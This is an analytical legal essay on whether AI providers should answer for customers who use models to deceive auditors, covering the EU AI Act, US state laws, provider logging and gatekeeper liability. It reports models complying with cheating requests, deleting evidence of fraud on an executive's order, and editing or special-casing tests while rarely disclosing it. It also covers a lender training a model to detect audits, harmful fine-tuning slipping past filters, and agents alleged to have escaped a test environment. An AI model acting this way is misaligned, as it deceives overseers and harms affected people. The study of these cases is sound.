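Hacker and Holweg, who discuss the rule as the AI Office first proposed it, accept that it is clear and spares many small businesses heavy paperwork. They object that compute is a poor measure of danger. Even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, and an attacker can do serious damage with a few poisoned training examples. A business can also change what a model does without using any training compute, by writing a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

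They also describe a gap the rule could leave. Somebody might fine-tune one of the largest models on hate speech and release it as a chatbot. If only original providers had model duties, nobody would have to assess the altered version's risks. The original provider didn't make the change and may not know about it, the person who made it wouldn't be a model provider, and an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system. The gap is smaller in the lender's case, because credit scoring is high-risk and the lender has duties as a system provider, at least from December 2027. It is larger for a company that deceives its auditors with a system outside the high-risk list.

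Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a second test. A business that modifies a model would assess the risks created by its change, and if it found a major one, it would count as a model provider however little compute it had used. They apply this test to system prompts that call for deceptive output, and raise the same concern about customised chatbots built to deceive people in negotiations. A lender that trained a model to recognise test applications would probably meet the second test easily.

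It's less clear what the second test would achieve against audit deception. As a model provider, the lender would have to document the alteration it was trying to hide, but a firm willing to deceive its auditor would presumably leave it out. The main benefit would be that an authority that later found the alteration could punish the lender for failing to document it, without having to prove fraud.

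The stricter test would add little to the original provider's responsibility. In Hacker and Holweg's view, that provider generally can't be liable for risks that arise only from how a customer applies the model, with narrow exceptions such as failing to warn about known limitations. They recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that an investigator can trace a fault by running the same inputs through the base and altered models. In the lender's case, the investigator could submit matched pairs of test and real applications. If only the altered model distinguished between them, the provider would have good evidence that its original model was sound. But if the provider also ran the altered model for the lender, the comparison wouldn't show what its staff knew about it.

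The threshold matters much less when the provider's own engineers do the fine-tuning, because the provider is then changing its own model and must already keep that model's training documentation up to date. It should arguably record the lender's feature in that documentation, which the AI Office could ask to see. That would have much the same effect as California's documentation rule for Bosch, although the AI Act has no rule specifically about test detection.

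### False information to the authorities

The Act does punish firms that mislead certain auditors. The fine depends on who gives the false information and who receives it.

| Who gives the information | Who receives it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm replying to a request, including the lender | A national authority, or an officially designated certification body | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
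| A firm whose AI system uses a model made by itself or its own corporate group | The AI Office | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
| A provider of a general-purpose model | The European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The limit in each case is the higher of the two amounts, except that smaller firms get the lower one for the €7.5 million fines. According to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, that penalty covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information supplied "in reply to a request". It therefore does not cover a false statement that a lender volunteers. It also does not cover lies to a private accountant, a bias auditor the lender has hired, or a firm that certifies information security.

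Notified bodies, the Act's officially designated certification bodies, won't examine the lender's credit system either. Biometric systems are currently the only listed high-risk use that may need assessment by one. For credit scoring, the lender carries out the conformity assessment itself. The first outsider to examine the system may be a national regulator following up a complaint, or a private auditor whom the Act doesn't protect.

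If the lender uses a hosted model to write a false reply to a regulator, the lender, not the model provider, is supplying the information. The provider would risk a fine only for its own answers to a regulator's questions.

The EU AI Act allows fines on model providers for carelessness as well as for intentional violations. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, breaks its other duties under the Act, or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

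The limits can allow a larger fine for a careless answer than for a deliberate lie. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for a careless answer to the Commission about its model, while a lender with a turnover of €300 million could pay at most €7.5 million for deliberately lying to its national regulator. However, authorities must keep fines proportionate, and the lender may also face prosecution for fraud and penalties under banking law.

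The Omnibus gave the AI Office detailed powers over AI systems built on a model from the same company. The Office can send a firm a simple request for information, which the firm may decline, though any answer must be correct. It can also order the firm to answer, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers would cover a model provider's own chatbot but not the lender's credit system, because the lender and the model provider are separate companies.

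Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but the Act gives a rejected loan applicant no right to compensation from the lender or the model provider.

### Where the Act does reach foreseeable misuse

The EU has made AI providers responsible for some of their customers' wrongdoing, in a ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if two other conditions are met:

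1. The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that somebody observes or reports.

The authorities don't have to show that the provider knew about a particular user. The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It sets higher expectations for a provider that keeps control of its system through a website or platform, and it allows for the different position of one that has released an open-source model. The ban therefore draws some of the distinctions that matter in the lender's case.

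Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for false evidence given to auditors, but it would be much harder to apply. A filter can often detect a prohibited image from the image alone, but detecting a false letter usually requires other information. The ban also excludes results that require significant technical modification. If a rule on audit deception had the same exclusion, a provider might escape responsibility for a lender's fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning would give it the most to inspect.

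The Act fines the lender for lying to a regulator and the model provider for its own failings. Reed and colleagues argue that the regulated business should remain primarily responsible, but that regulation should better recognise where other firms in the chain shape the risk, according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The Act only partly does this, because it divides duties mainly by role, and a model provider's role is the same whether or not its staff know what the lender is doing.

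### State laws in America

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. California, New York and Colorado have passed some of the most important state laws, which differ mainly in whom they cover.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law bars all covered developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how they manage them. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own plans. Both rules exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties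 of up to $1 million per violation.

This rule against audit deception applies when the developer is the one under audit. A catastrophic risk means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A lender's false answers about discrimination fall far below that threshold. Fine-tuning a model would not make the lender a developer either. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the compute total, but a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute. The lender in the example above used less than a five-millionth of that amount.

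SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. One kind occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category doesn't cover a model that deceives someone else on a customer's instructions.

AB 316, another California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no compute threshold, so it applies to a lender that has fine-tuned a model as well as to the company that trained it. But it creates no new liability, and a provider can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that it didn't cause it, or that the lender was more to blame. In a typical audit deception the model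 did what the customer asked, so a provider would want to make those arguments anyway. AB 316 would be more useful if a lender's chatbot had invented a false answer by itself and the lender tried to blame the software.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, partly because of changes Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the largest developers' safety plans, incident reports and false statements about their own models, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The department also supervises many lenders in New York, so it could question both a lender and the company whose model the lender uses. That might make it easier to compare their answers, but the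 Act gives the department no power to punish the developer for what the lender said.

Colorado came closest to regulating the lender's situation. Its 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions about loans, jobs, housing and other important matters. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination in the intended uses of their systems. It also counted anyone as a developer who deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, however little compute the change took.

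That test is based on the effect of a change, an approach Hacker and Holweg would like the EU to adopt. A lender that trained its model to discriminate would have met the test. If the model already discriminated and the lender only trained it to behave well in front of an auditor, the lender could have argued that the risk wasn't new. No court considered the point, because the law never took effect in that form. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will still have to give customers documentation about such systems, but that information again goes to the lender, not its auditor.

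All these state laws face some risk from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome will depend on the courts or Congress.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would change a provider's position more than any of the state laws. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failings. A business that used somebody else's AI would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

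As introduced, the bill defines harm to include financial injury, unlike the EU's Product Liability Directive and the American rule on components. The lender's rejected applicants might therefore have a claim against the lender and perhaps the model provider. They would still have to prove the model was defective, and the provider could reply that the lender had created the defect.

Around the beginning of October 2026, several senators from both parties proposed going further, calling for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for the systems' misuse. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents and other potential harms, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability for misuse could in principle cover a provider whose customer deceives an auditor.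 How much it would add to the existing law on accomplices would depend on the state of mind that prosecutors had to prove, since a crime that required knowledge would add little.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the company's own conduct rather than a customer's. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards for these experiments, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public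 about its precautions, and of obstructing the investigation by refusing to provide details. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI built the models, chose the test environment and ran the agents itself, with no customer involved, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI knew about anyone else's plan. A provider is in a very different position when a lender uses its model to write a false letter, because the lender decides what to ask for and what to send.

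California brought the suit under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and it had relied on similar laws against Bosch. A state that wanted to pursue a model provider over a customer's deception would probably start with such laws too, because they don't depend on a model's size or on whether the provider fits a listed regulated role.

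## What can a provider see, refuse and report?

In practice, what a provider knew or should have known about a customer's deception depends on which records it keeps, how long it keeps them and whether its staff may read them.

### Prompts and replies

A lender that asks a hosted model for a false letter usually leaves a record with the provider, but only for a short time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, replies and the results of software that looks for misuse. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

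A thirty-day retention period is short for auditing. If an auditor visits once a year and doubts a letter from six months earlier, the provider has probably deleted its copy of the prompt, and the lender may hold the only one left.

OpenAI approves some business customers for *zero data retention*, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or replies after processing a request. Software still checks each request separately. A lender has honest reasons to want zero data retention, since its prompts may contain borrowers' financial details, but the setting also means that OpenAI keeps no evidence of a false letter.

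OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys only the customer holds. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the alert but can't read the text behind it. The customer sees the full alert and may share the text with OpenAI.

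This works well for an honest company that wants to clear up a false alarm, but in the lender's case OpenAI would have to ask the suspect for the evidence. A provider isn't deliberately ignorant just because it chose a private system for all its business customers before suspecting any of them. But if its software flags probable fraud, the lender refuses to show the provider anything when asked to explain, and the provider carries on as before, it starts to look like Scientific-Atlanta's finance chief, who asked for proof of Adelphia's marketing, got nothing credible and paid anyway.

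OpenAI reserves the right to keep and read a particular customer's flagged messages, even if that customer has zero retention. It must first notify the customer in writing, and its purpose must be to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A false letter about loans might not qualify, and a lender that received the notice would presumably stop using that account to write such letters.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set stricter terms for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that this overrode earlier zero-retention agreements and that Anthropic logs any human access to the data. Anthropic has since announced a system that lets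 customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, which it plans to release in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can have zero retention for their internal business applications, which seem to include drafting letters to an auditor.

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company or another firm's software. Anthropic's 30-day rule also covered customers who came through third parties, so a provider can insist on its own terms for them. If it doesn't, the intermediary may hold the useful records. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from a 2024 workshop, says that companies hosting models for others may be able to monitor use much as application developers can. If the lender writes its letter in an office program with a built-in model, the program's maker knows who the lender is, while the model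 provider may see only the program maker's account.

### Training files, downloads and project records

A fine-tuning service leaves better evidence. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until someone deletes them, and it doesn't offer zero retention for either, so it can inspect the examples that taught the model to treat test applications differently. But the customer can delete its files, and a lender that already has its altered model has little reason to keep them.

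The provider also knows something about who the customer is. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including verification of their identity and their use of the service. Under such terms, a provider could ask a lender why its training data distinguishes between two kinds of loan application. The lender might lie, but it would have to invent an explanation that fit the data.

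When people run an open-weight model themselves, its provider has no account to check or log to read. Partnership on AI notes that many open models can run on fairly cheap hardware, possibly with nobody monitoring them directly. In 2024 it also found no robust way to watermark text, so an auditor holding a false letter might be unable to trace it to a particular model.

The provider's own engineers leave the fullest record. A custom project produces a specification, emails, test results and meeting minutes, which companies often keep for years. The Volkswagen dealers used such records against Bosch. Privacy settings make little difference here, because the engineers who built the feature already know how it works.

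### What models do when told to be dishonest

A provider can also train its model to refuse dishonest requests, which doesn't require anyone to read the customer's messages. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how models respond to such requests.

In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report the results of ten die rolls. The instruction writers earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some of the agents were language models and the others were human (975 people took that role). About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. When the instructions asked for full cheating (reporting a six every time), GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.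 About half of the human agents refused, although they earned more by complying.

The researchers then ran an experiment closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross as a tax. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll experiment. Human agents complied with 25% to 40% of such requests across the two experiments. The models may have complied less often in the tax experiment because the rule against tax evasion is so well known.

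Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings:

- **General:** dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity.
- **Specific:** reporting the die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty.
- **Prohibitive:** the model may not misreport die rolls under any circumstances.

Each warning appeared either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll experiment, the warnings reduced cheating overall, mostly because all of them worked well on GPT-4. For the other three models, full cheating remained the most common response unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. That version also worked best in the tax experiment, where the specific warning in the system prompt had no significant effect.

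A general-purpose provider can easily give every customer's model the same general warning, but it can't write a separate prohibition for every figure that somebody might misreport to an auditor. A company that sells a model for one purpose, such as preparing financial confirmations, could write such prohibitions much more easily.

The experiments also gave the models information that they would often lack when working for the lender. A model asked to report a six when the die shows a two has both numbers. If the lender supplies only the false figure, even a model that never knowingly misreports anything will write the letter. Better training would catch a lender who carelessly pastes in the real figures too.

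Two earlier experiments in the same research are relevant to fine-tuning. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. Honesty fell to about 50% when they picked the examples a machine learned from, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. These methods let people get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly how. A lender's staff might similarly choose training data that gets the system through its audit, and never record that they chose it for that purpose. Their files would be weaker evidence of intent than an explicit prompt.

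The language models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. In January 2026, *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models, several of them newer, on hiding evidence from the authorities. Each model acted as an agent monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to tell the chief executive and then federal investigators. The chief executive invites him to the basement, and the employee writes to a colleague that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the agent to delete everything the employee sent that day.

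Each of the 16 models went through this scenario ten times. Twelve deleted the messages in at least half of their runs, and the 16 models deleted them in 105 of 160 runs overall. In 85 of those runs, the model's written reasoning showed that it was suppressing evidence of fraud or violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.2, never deleted the messages. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

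One melodramatic scenario can't show how often models would help a business mislead its auditor, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The variation between models does show that a provider can build a model that refuses at least a flagrant request to destroy evidence, which would help a claimant argue that a reasonable alternative design existed. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused every time here, had nearly always cheated on die rolls when asked. So a model's refusal to conceal a violent crime is a poor guide to whether it would refuse to adjust a figure in a routine report.

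Models can also mislead people without being asked to. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so an honest solution couldn't pass all five. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of their attempts, either by editing the tests or by adding a special case for the contradictory test. They mentioned the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

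Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change to a file made no significant difference. Adding one sentence stating that the specification took priority eliminated the cheating, so much of it may have come from conflicting instructions. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut when Ozer and Nti only asked it what it would do in similar dilemmas, so a provider that wants to know whether its model reports honestly has to watch it work. If an honest lender's model quietly adjusts a result before an audit, the lender has planned no deception that anyone could discover, and the provider may be the only party that could have prevented the adjustment.

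Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so tests of the original model are no guarantee about a customer's altered version.

### What the rules of use forbid

Two leading providers forbid most of what the lender does, though neither mentions auditors in its rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits generating content for fraud, creating falsified financial records and promoting discriminatory practices. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

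Anthropic and OpenAI also have rules about lending. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any credit decision that its model recommends, unless the person is only carrying out a decision already made or the model is applying a fixed formula. It also requires that applicants be told the lender used AI. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. A lender that lets its altered model decide applications alone therefore breaks the rules even if its auditor never asks a question. A provider can detect this violation more easily than it can detect a lie to an auditor.

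Deception that isn't clearly fraud is harder to classify. A company might train its system to behave well in front of a safety evaluator merely to protect its reputation. OpenAI's ban on deceit covers this on a natural reading. Anthropic bans products that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. That could cover it too, though the rule doesn't seem to have been written with evaluators in mind. OpenAI comes closest to naming the problem in its terms for national security customers, which refer to separate principles against evading "legal obligations, oversight, or accountability". It could apply the same wording to all its customers.

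### Who pays if somebody sues

Anthropic's commercial terms require the customer to defend Anthropic, and pay any judgment, if a third party sues over the customer's data or over a use that breaks the usage policy. OpenAI's standard business contract, in a version from May 2025, has a similar requirement that also covers any application the customer builds. In return, both companies protect customers against certain intellectual property claims, but neither promises to protect a customer whose auditor has received a false answer.

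Every customer signs an AI provider's standard indemnity, so it doesn't suggest that the provider knows about any cheating, unlike the indemnity Bosch requested from Volkswagen in 2008. If the provider's lawyers asked this lender for extra protection after reading the lender's specification, that request would suggest the provider knew.

The indemnity may also fail when the provider most needs it. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of law, so a provider with those terms couldn't use them to recover its losses if it had knowingly helped the lender commit fraud. OpenAI's has no such exception, but courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing. A lender whose fraud has just come to light may also have no money left to pay.

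Both contracts limit what the provider owes its customer to roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI lifts the limit for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms list no such exception, though they apply only as far as the law allows. These limits bind only the two parties to the contract, so they don't restrict a rejected applicant's valid claim against the provider. They matter more to an honest lender whose model misreported something unprompted. If the lender paid $50,000 for the year and then lost its licence, it could normally recover no more than $50,000 from the provider.

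The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) found similar terms at all five developers it examined, which supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed responsibility for quality and accuracy. At that time Anthropic required business customers to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had broken no rule, so the indemnity it requires now is narrower.

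### What enforcement has found

Providers publish reports on the misuse they detect. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes several cases from a report OpenAI issued in February. Scammers used a group of accounts to run a dating scam on Indonesian men that probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Others posed as law firms and impersonated real lawyers and US law enforcement to target people who had already been defrauded. Another user, with links to Chinese law enforcement, tried to organise a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister.

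These cases show that OpenAI can find deception among its users and is willing to publicise it. None of the cases Reuters lists involves a business deceiving its auditor, which would be harder to spot. A scammer may use several accounts and write to many strangers, some of whom complain. The lender has one paid account in its own name and sends a few polite letters to one recipient, which won't complain unless it discovers the deception.

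A list of detected cases also can't show how many the provider missed, or how many honest customers it suspected by mistake. To judge whether a provider "should have known" about the lender, a court would want to know how many accounts the software flagged for this kind of misuse, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many turned out to belong to customers who were deceiving an auditor.

### Could AI providers follow Bosch's rules?

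The five steps in Bosch's consent judgments suit some AI services much better than others.

| Bosch's rule | Hosted model | Fine-tuning service | Open weights | Custom engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the request | By software, if the text itself is suspicious | Workable for training files and stated purpose | Nothing to assess after release | Workable |
| Keep records for five years | Workable for alerts and decisions, not for every prompt | Workable, if customers can't delete everything | Only for the provider's own checks before release | Workable |
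| Raise concerns | Workable after an alert | Workable before training starts | Rarely, as the user is unknown | Workable |
| Require senior approval | Only for a few serious cases | Workable for flagged jobs | Only for the release itself | Workable |
| Notify the authorities | Seldom, as proof is usually lacking | Sometimes | Only if an outsider supplies the evidence | Workable |

**Assessing requests.** Bosch has to look for functions that behave differently in testing and in normal use. A fine-tuning provider could make a similar check by asking each customer whether the fine-tuned model needs to distinguish tests from real cases, and why. An honest lender can answer easily, and if the dishonest lender answers no, the provider can compare that answer with the training examples. A provider of a hosted model couldn't sensibly ask this before every prompt.

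**Keeping records.** Keeping every customer's prompts for five years, about 60 times as long as OpenAI's usual 30 days, would create a huge store of confidential material that thieves and litigants would both want. But New York required Bosch to keep only its *conclusions*, which a provider could do even with zero data retention. It could record that its software raised a fraud alert of a certain severity, what the provider asked the customer and what the provider decided, without keeping any of the lender's text. California's version, which also requires Bosch to keep the requests, would be reasonable for fine-tuning files and engineering specifications.

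**Raising concerns.** Bosch must discuss its worries with the carmaker before it finishes the work. A fine-tuning provider that does the same gives a dishonest lender time to delete the files, so the provider should save a copy first. OpenAI's contract already allows it to retain abusive content after the agreement ends. The discussion is still worth having, because most customers with odd-looking data will have an innocent explanation.

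**Senior approval.** Two senior people can't approve every prompt, and waiting for their approval would make the model impractical to use. They could approve fine-tuning jobs that the software has flagged, especially for credit, hiring and other uses where the provider already requires human review. For open weights, they could approve the release after considering how easily people might misuse the model, but they can't control what a lender does with its copy afterwards. The rule fits custom engineering almost exactly, and senior approval there would make it harder for the provider to claim later that only a junior engineer had understood the feature.

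**Notifying the authorities.** Contracts can restrict a provider's freedom to report a customer. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, everything a business customer submits is confidential. Anthropic may disclose it when a law or court requires, but the confidentiality clause has no exception for volunteering a suspicion of fraud. OpenAI's terms allow more disclosure. Once OpenAI has suspended or terminated a customer's access, it may share information about abusive content if this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. Rejected applicants could well count as third parties.

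A legal duty to report would remove the obstacle in both contracts. US law already requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review even when the customer has zero data retention. But a false letter is much harder to recognise than such an image, so a workable duty would probably have to apply only once somebody at the provider had confirmed the deception. A provider could then avoid the duty by never reaching a conclusion, which is also the weakness of Bosch's duty to report.

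The provider would also need to know whom to tell. Bosch's judgments name the agencies to notify, but a model provider may not know which regulator supervises the lender, or that the auditor is a private firm with no public role. A rule for AI would therefore have to name a single office to receive the reports and pass them on.

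## Would making providers liable reduce the deception?

Making providers liable when their customers deceive auditors could reduce the deception in two ways. Providers would have more reason to question, refuse or report dishonest customers, and those customers would be more likely to be caught. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI providers, so the evidence is mostly economic theory and experience with accountants, landlords and online platforms.

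### Kraakman's gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to liability for private parties who can disrupt someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, an accountant can stop a company from selling shares on the basis of false accounts by refusing to approve them. Similarly, an AI provider can refuse to run its model for a customer who uses it to deceive auditors.

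Kraakman regarded punishing the wrongdoer as the normal way to enforce the law, and gatekeeper liability as a supplement. It is likely to work only under four conditions:

1. Direct penalties can't deter the wrong, perhaps because the wrongdoer is hard to catch or too poor to pay.
2. The gatekeeper doesn't already have enough reason of its own to prevent the wrong.
3. The gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, even though the wrongdoer would rather deal with someone less careful.
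4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost.

Supporters of provider liability have good arguments on the first two conditions. Opponents have good arguments on the last two.

### Why a provider might make a good gatekeeper

The lender could prevent the harm more easily than anyone else, by telling the truth. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, make the same point about people who misuse platforms such as Facebook and Amazon. Ideally the law would hold only those people liable, but they are often hard to identify or unable to pay. In that case, the provider may be the one of the remaining parties that can most easily prevent the harm.

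How much provider liability would help depends heavily on the deployer's wealth. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of research on when one party should pay for another's wrongs, reports broad agreement that the case for adding a solvent defendant grows as the wrongdoer's assets shrink relative to the harm. Making the provider liable would achieve little when the deployer is a large bank that can pay for its own fraud, but it could achieve more when the deployer is a start-up lender with few assets.

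Fines aren't the only penalty, since managers can go to prison however poor their company is. The men who faked client notes in Minnesota may do so. But prison deters only people who think they might get caught, and a lender that deceives its auditor is trying to make sure it isn't caught.

The provider also earns the same fees from a dishonest lender as from an honest one. Opponents of liability often argue that a company will police its customers anyway, because it needs people to trust its service. Spier and Van Loo answer that this works only when the victims are customers who can leave. They think the case for liability is strongest when the victims are "involuntary bystanders". The lender's rejected applicants fit that description because they didn't choose the provider. The lender chose it, and may prefer a provider that doesn't check how its models are used.

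A large provider has little financial reason to protect a dishonest lender, since one lender's fees are trivial to it and a scandal might drive away honest customers. But because the fees are so small, it also has little to gain by spending money to find that lender.

A provider's other advantage is that it sees many customers. An auditor may see a particular trick once in a career, but the same trick may appear in dozens of training files on one fine-tuning service, and the provider needs to build only one detector for it. Spier and Van Loo argue that automated monitoring has weakened the old excuse that policing users is impractical. They note that Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely automatically. The comparison somewhat overstates what AI providers can do, because a fake account is much easier to recognise than a false letter from a real company.

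### Why dishonest customers might get past it

Kraakman writes that how well gatekeeping works against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily people can avoid the honest gatekeepers. A lender can avoid a hosted service by downloading an open-weight model, and it doesn't need the most capable model to write a plausible letter. Liability might therefore drive some dishonest customers to use models where no provider can monitor them.

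The best reply is that switching to another tool takes time and skill, and many fraudsters have little of either. The Minnesota defendants used ChatGPT, one of the most convenient tools available. This reply is reasonable for people who forge a few documents but weak for a lender that is altering a credit model, since the lender presumably already employs engineers.

Even a hosted fine-tuning service can fail to detect harmful fine-tuning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. Their training data evaded both dataset inspection and filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

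Screening also means watching honest customers, and American courts have been wary of rules that encourage such monitoring. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, discussed on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a tenant injured in a gang shootout at a mobile home park sued the landlord for renting to known gang members. The California Supreme Court refused to require landlords to turn away tenants they believed to be gang members. Another court declined to pressure e-mail services into censoring their users.

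Providers might also misuse the power to judge their customers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators already make large firms inspect the businesses they deal with and punish violations. This helps underfunded agencies, but if they design it badly, it gives companies broad, unaccountable authority. An honest lender that loses its account because of a mistaken fraud alert may have nobody to appeal to.

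Legislators could meet part of this objection by limiting required inspections to files used to train models for decisions about credit, jobs and the like, and by requiring providers to hear a customer's explanation before closing an account.

*Beware of the Watchdog* argues that gatekeeper liability can be morally objectionable, both in fairness and in its consequences, because it targets intermediaries instead of the primary wrongdoers. The Cato Institute (2021) makes a related point about neutral tools with the example of bank robbers who tried to order getaway cars through Uber. Few people would blame Uber for that.

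It can be fair to hold a provider liable for its own failure, such as ignoring a clear warning, because this doesn't transfer the lender's guilt to the provider. The effect on the lender is a harder problem. Kraakman notes in his survey that liability for a party that can't monitor the wrongdoer may even reduce safety, because the wrongdoer then expects to pay less. If a court split $3 million in damages equally between a solvent lender and its provider, the lender would save $1.5 million. A court could avoid this by making the provider pay only what the victims can't collect from the lender, or by letting the provider recover its payment from the lender.

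Compliance costs could also favour large firms. A screening system that costs $1 million a year would cost $100 per customer for a provider with 10,000 customers, but $10,000 per customer for a provider with 100. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on companies that supply models might entrench those companies' power, especially if they respond by forbidding their customers to modify anything.

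An exemption for small providers would help, but dishonest lenders would then know which providers to use. It is probably better to require less of small providers than to exempt them completely. Spier and Van Loo would have courts consider a platform's technical and financial ability to prevent harm, which allows for lower requirements for small providers.

### A worked example

Some invented figures show how these arguments interact. Suppose a deployer would gain $1 million by deceiving its auditor, who catches 10% of such deceptions. The deployer has $2 million in assets, so it can't pay more than that in penalties. The expected penalty is at most 0.10 × $2 million = $0.2 million. This is less than the gain, so a deployer that cares only about money will deceive the auditor.

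Because the provider is now liable, it screens its customers and catches 60% of deceptions, independently of the auditor. The probability that a deception escapes both checks is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the chance of discovery is 64%. The expected penalty rises to 0.64 × $2 million = $1.28 million, so deception is no longer profitable.

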